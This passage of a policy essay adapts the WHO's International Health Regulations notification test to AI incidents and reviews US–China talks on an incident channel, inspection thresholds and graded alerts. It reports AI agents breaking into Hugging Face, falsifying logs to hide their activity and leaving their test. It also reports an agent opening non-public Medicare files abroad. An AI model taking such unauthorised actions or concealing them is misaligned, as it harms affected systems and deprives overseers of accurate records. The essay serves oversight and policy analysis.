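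An AI body would probably be just as reluctant. If it could demand entry to an American or Chinese data centre only by accusing the host government of cheating, its director would think hard about the consequences for the whole treaty.

### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, separate the report of an event from the decision that it is an emergency. Annex 2 gives health officials four questions:

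- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). It has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notice. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, the state must report even a single case, regardless of the answers.

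The questions take judgement, but an official can answer them before anybody knows how bad the outbreak will become. The test doesn't require proof of harm, so an unusual disease close to a busy border can qualify while only a few people are ill. And the WHO doesn't have to wait for the state to report an outbreak, because it can follow up press reports and ask the government to confirm them.

The WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts. The event has to be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through its spread, and be one that may need a coordinated response. Meeting these criteria does not oblige the director-general to declare an emergency.

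The WHO announced Guinea's Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days later. By then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths, and the outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails from June in which WHO officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, hurt their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca.

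The WHO took 30 days to declare COVID-19 an international emergency. It picked up a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December 2019 and asked China for details the next day. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, but the members were divided, and the director-general waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were about 7,800 confirmed cases worldwide, 82 of them outside China. In its first statement, the committee complained that it could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A review of the Ebola response had recommended the same in 2015.

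In 2024 the members added a level above the existing one. The amended regulations let the director-general declare a "pandemic emergency" when a disease is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and needs closer international cooperation. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except for states that had rejected them, including the United States. Negotiators had also discussed an early alert below the emergency level, but they left it out of the final text. The new level does little about hesitation at the start of an outbreak.

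Governments also have reason to fear the reporting step. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and dozens of countries quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. A country that had tested less carefully would have avoided those restrictions for a while.

### The same questions for two AI incidents

No agreement applies a test like Annex 2 to AI, but its questions are easy to adapt. A hypothetical version might require a notice if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes: Did the event cause serious harm, or could it have? Did the system behave in a way its developer did not expect? Did the event affect another country? Might another government respond by blocking the system or treating the event as an attack?

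Nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited by the American broadcaster VOA. Developers around the world rely on Hugging Face, so the potential harm was serious and international. OpenAI had not expected its agents to leave the test. Three of the four answers are therefore yes, and the United States would have had to notify regardless of the fourth.

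The Australian case is closer. The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal reached no sensitive personal data, so the answer on serious harm is probably no. A hostile response was also unlikely between allies. But the agent opened non-public files without permission, and it did so in another country. The answers to the other two questions are therefore yes, and a notice would be due, although a test based only on damage would not have required one.

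The delay in telling Canberra is a reason to add a deadline, and the drafters would have to decide when the notice period should begin. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Under the 72-hour limit in the health regulations, a notice would have been due by 16 July if the period began when the attack ended, or by 23 July if it began when OpenAI reached that conclusion. The earlier deadline would have required a government to report before it knew that its own company was involved, but with the later one, companies could gain time by investigating slowly.

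A government can also pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that before the United States and China could notify each other of serious incidents, each would need domestic rules that make large AI companies report them. An agreement between governments therefore has to cover both the company's report to its own government and that government's report to the affected country.

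The test would probably produce too many notices. A new virus usually starts in one place, but an AI agent can contact computers in ten countries in a minute, so officials would almost always answer yes to the question about other countries. One more yes would then be enough to require a notice. If agents often act outside their instructions, officials could receive too many reports about trivial events, or might start to treat such behaviour as normal and answer no. Drafters could require three yes answers, but the Medicare incident would then no longer meet the test.

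### What Washington and Beijing have settled

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but have not publicly defined what counts as one. Both governments announced a communication channel after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

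The sources also differ on how severe an incident must be. The White House fact sheet refers simply to incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, spoke on 10 November of alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes a channel for major emergencies. An agent reading a few non-public files might count as an incident under the White House's wording but not under Bessent's.

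Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had said he did not want to open up American work to China, and this reluctance may limit how much either side would disclose about an incident.

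The most specific result is a reported agreement between the presidents that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, which Bessent described after the talks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. By late November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The governments would also have to define "major" and "involved", since an officer who approves 500 computer-selected targets in a minute is involved but has little control over the decisions.

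The US and China set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, 聯合新聞網 reported. They went into it with a senior official leading each delegation and an agreement in principle on a channel for incident alerts, but without a published definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or named offices to send and receive the alerts. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

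This makes the Cold War hotline a poor comparison. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that the hotline worked because Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Without a threshold, it argues, nobody would know when to use a hotline. It also urges other countries to help define an AI incident before the United States and China do so between themselves.

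The American experts VOA interviewed expect different triggers. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare incident had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's condition but not Chan's.

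The two governments could agree more easily on harm as the condition, because fewer events would meet it and neither would have to report embarrassing near misses. But the channel is supposed to prevent misunderstandings, and a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid needs to know at once whether somebody sent it. By the time there is a blackout, that government may already have reached its own conclusion about who was responsible. Triolo's condition suits the channel's purpose better, though it would produce more notices.

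Chinese commentary has raised the same gaps. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved in the US–China AI talks for its piece *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the November round could define and grade major risks, then settle which events governments should report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if they don't. It also argues that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. That is a good reason to start with a rough definition instead of waiting for a perfect one.

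### Remedies and their false alarms

An automatic trigger removes a decision that governments keep avoiding, which is whether an event is important enough to act on. A treaty could require a notice whenever an agent reaches a computer outside its test network, even if nobody considers the event important. This would increase false alarms, because a faulty setting that let a harmless program contact an outside server would also require a notice. Automatic triggers work best when the consequence is small, since governments would be unlikely to accept a rule that automatically halted a company's training. They also still depend on somebody detecting and recording the event.

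Letting a minority of states start an inspection prevents a majority, or one powerful state, from blocking it. To see how many states should have to agree, suppose ten states watch a suspected violator. Each has a 30% chance of having evidence and being willing to act on it if there is a violation, and a 5% chance of mistakenly requesting an inspection if there isn't.

| States needed | Chance of an inspection if the violation is real | Chance of an inspection if there is none |
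|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 40% |
| Three | 62% | 1% |

Requiring three states to request an inspection removes nearly all the false alarms, but also more than a third of the justified inspections. The calculation assumes that the states act independently, which allies sharing the same intelligence would not. The chemical convention suggests that the 30% may be too high. It lets a single state start a challenge, but if every state is unwilling, no inspection would happen under either rule. Technical staff could instead choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

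Under coverage by default, a training run comes under oversight if its developer cannot produce records of it, and stays there until the developer does. This remedy could cause more false alarms than any other. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 declared runs were dangerous. If 40 developers lost their records through ordinary carelessness, the rule would cover about 49 harmless runs for every dangerous one. The proportion would improve if developers with something to hide were more likely to lose their records, and careful developers would soon learn to keep theirs. A small company with poor bookkeeping would still come under oversight for reasons that have little to do with danger.

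The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has argued for graded response levels instead of a single red line. Experience with the International Health Regulations supports him, because the experts who met over COVID-19 had to choose between a full emergency and none. With grades, an official can issue a mild warning early, on weaker evidence, and raise the level later. If an AI agent escaped from a test, a message between technical offices might be enough. If the agent reached critical systems abroad, or its developer could not stop it, the governments might have to preserve and share the evidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

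Grading incidents by severity would increase false alarms at the lowest levels and probably reduce them at the highest, because officials would no longer have to declare an emergency just to get attention. But a director who fears a powerful government can keep an incident at the mildest level for months, so the treaty should set conditions that raise the level automatically, such as 48 hours without control over the agent.

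Scheduled tests of the procedure add few false alarms, provided everyone can tell a drill from a real alert. In 2018 a worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so a fault would not have stayed hidden until a crisis. Regular tests would also be useful between Washington and Beijing, where the difficulty has often been getting an answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

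Practice has its limits. The OPCW's inspectors rehearse challenge inspections, but no state has ever requested one. A drill for the AI channel could test the two governments' judgement as well as the telephone line. Each year they could take the same ten invented incidents, decide separately which ones they would report and at what level, and exchange their answers. If they disagreed on six of the ten, they would learn, before a real agent got into a power grid, that they did not share a definition.
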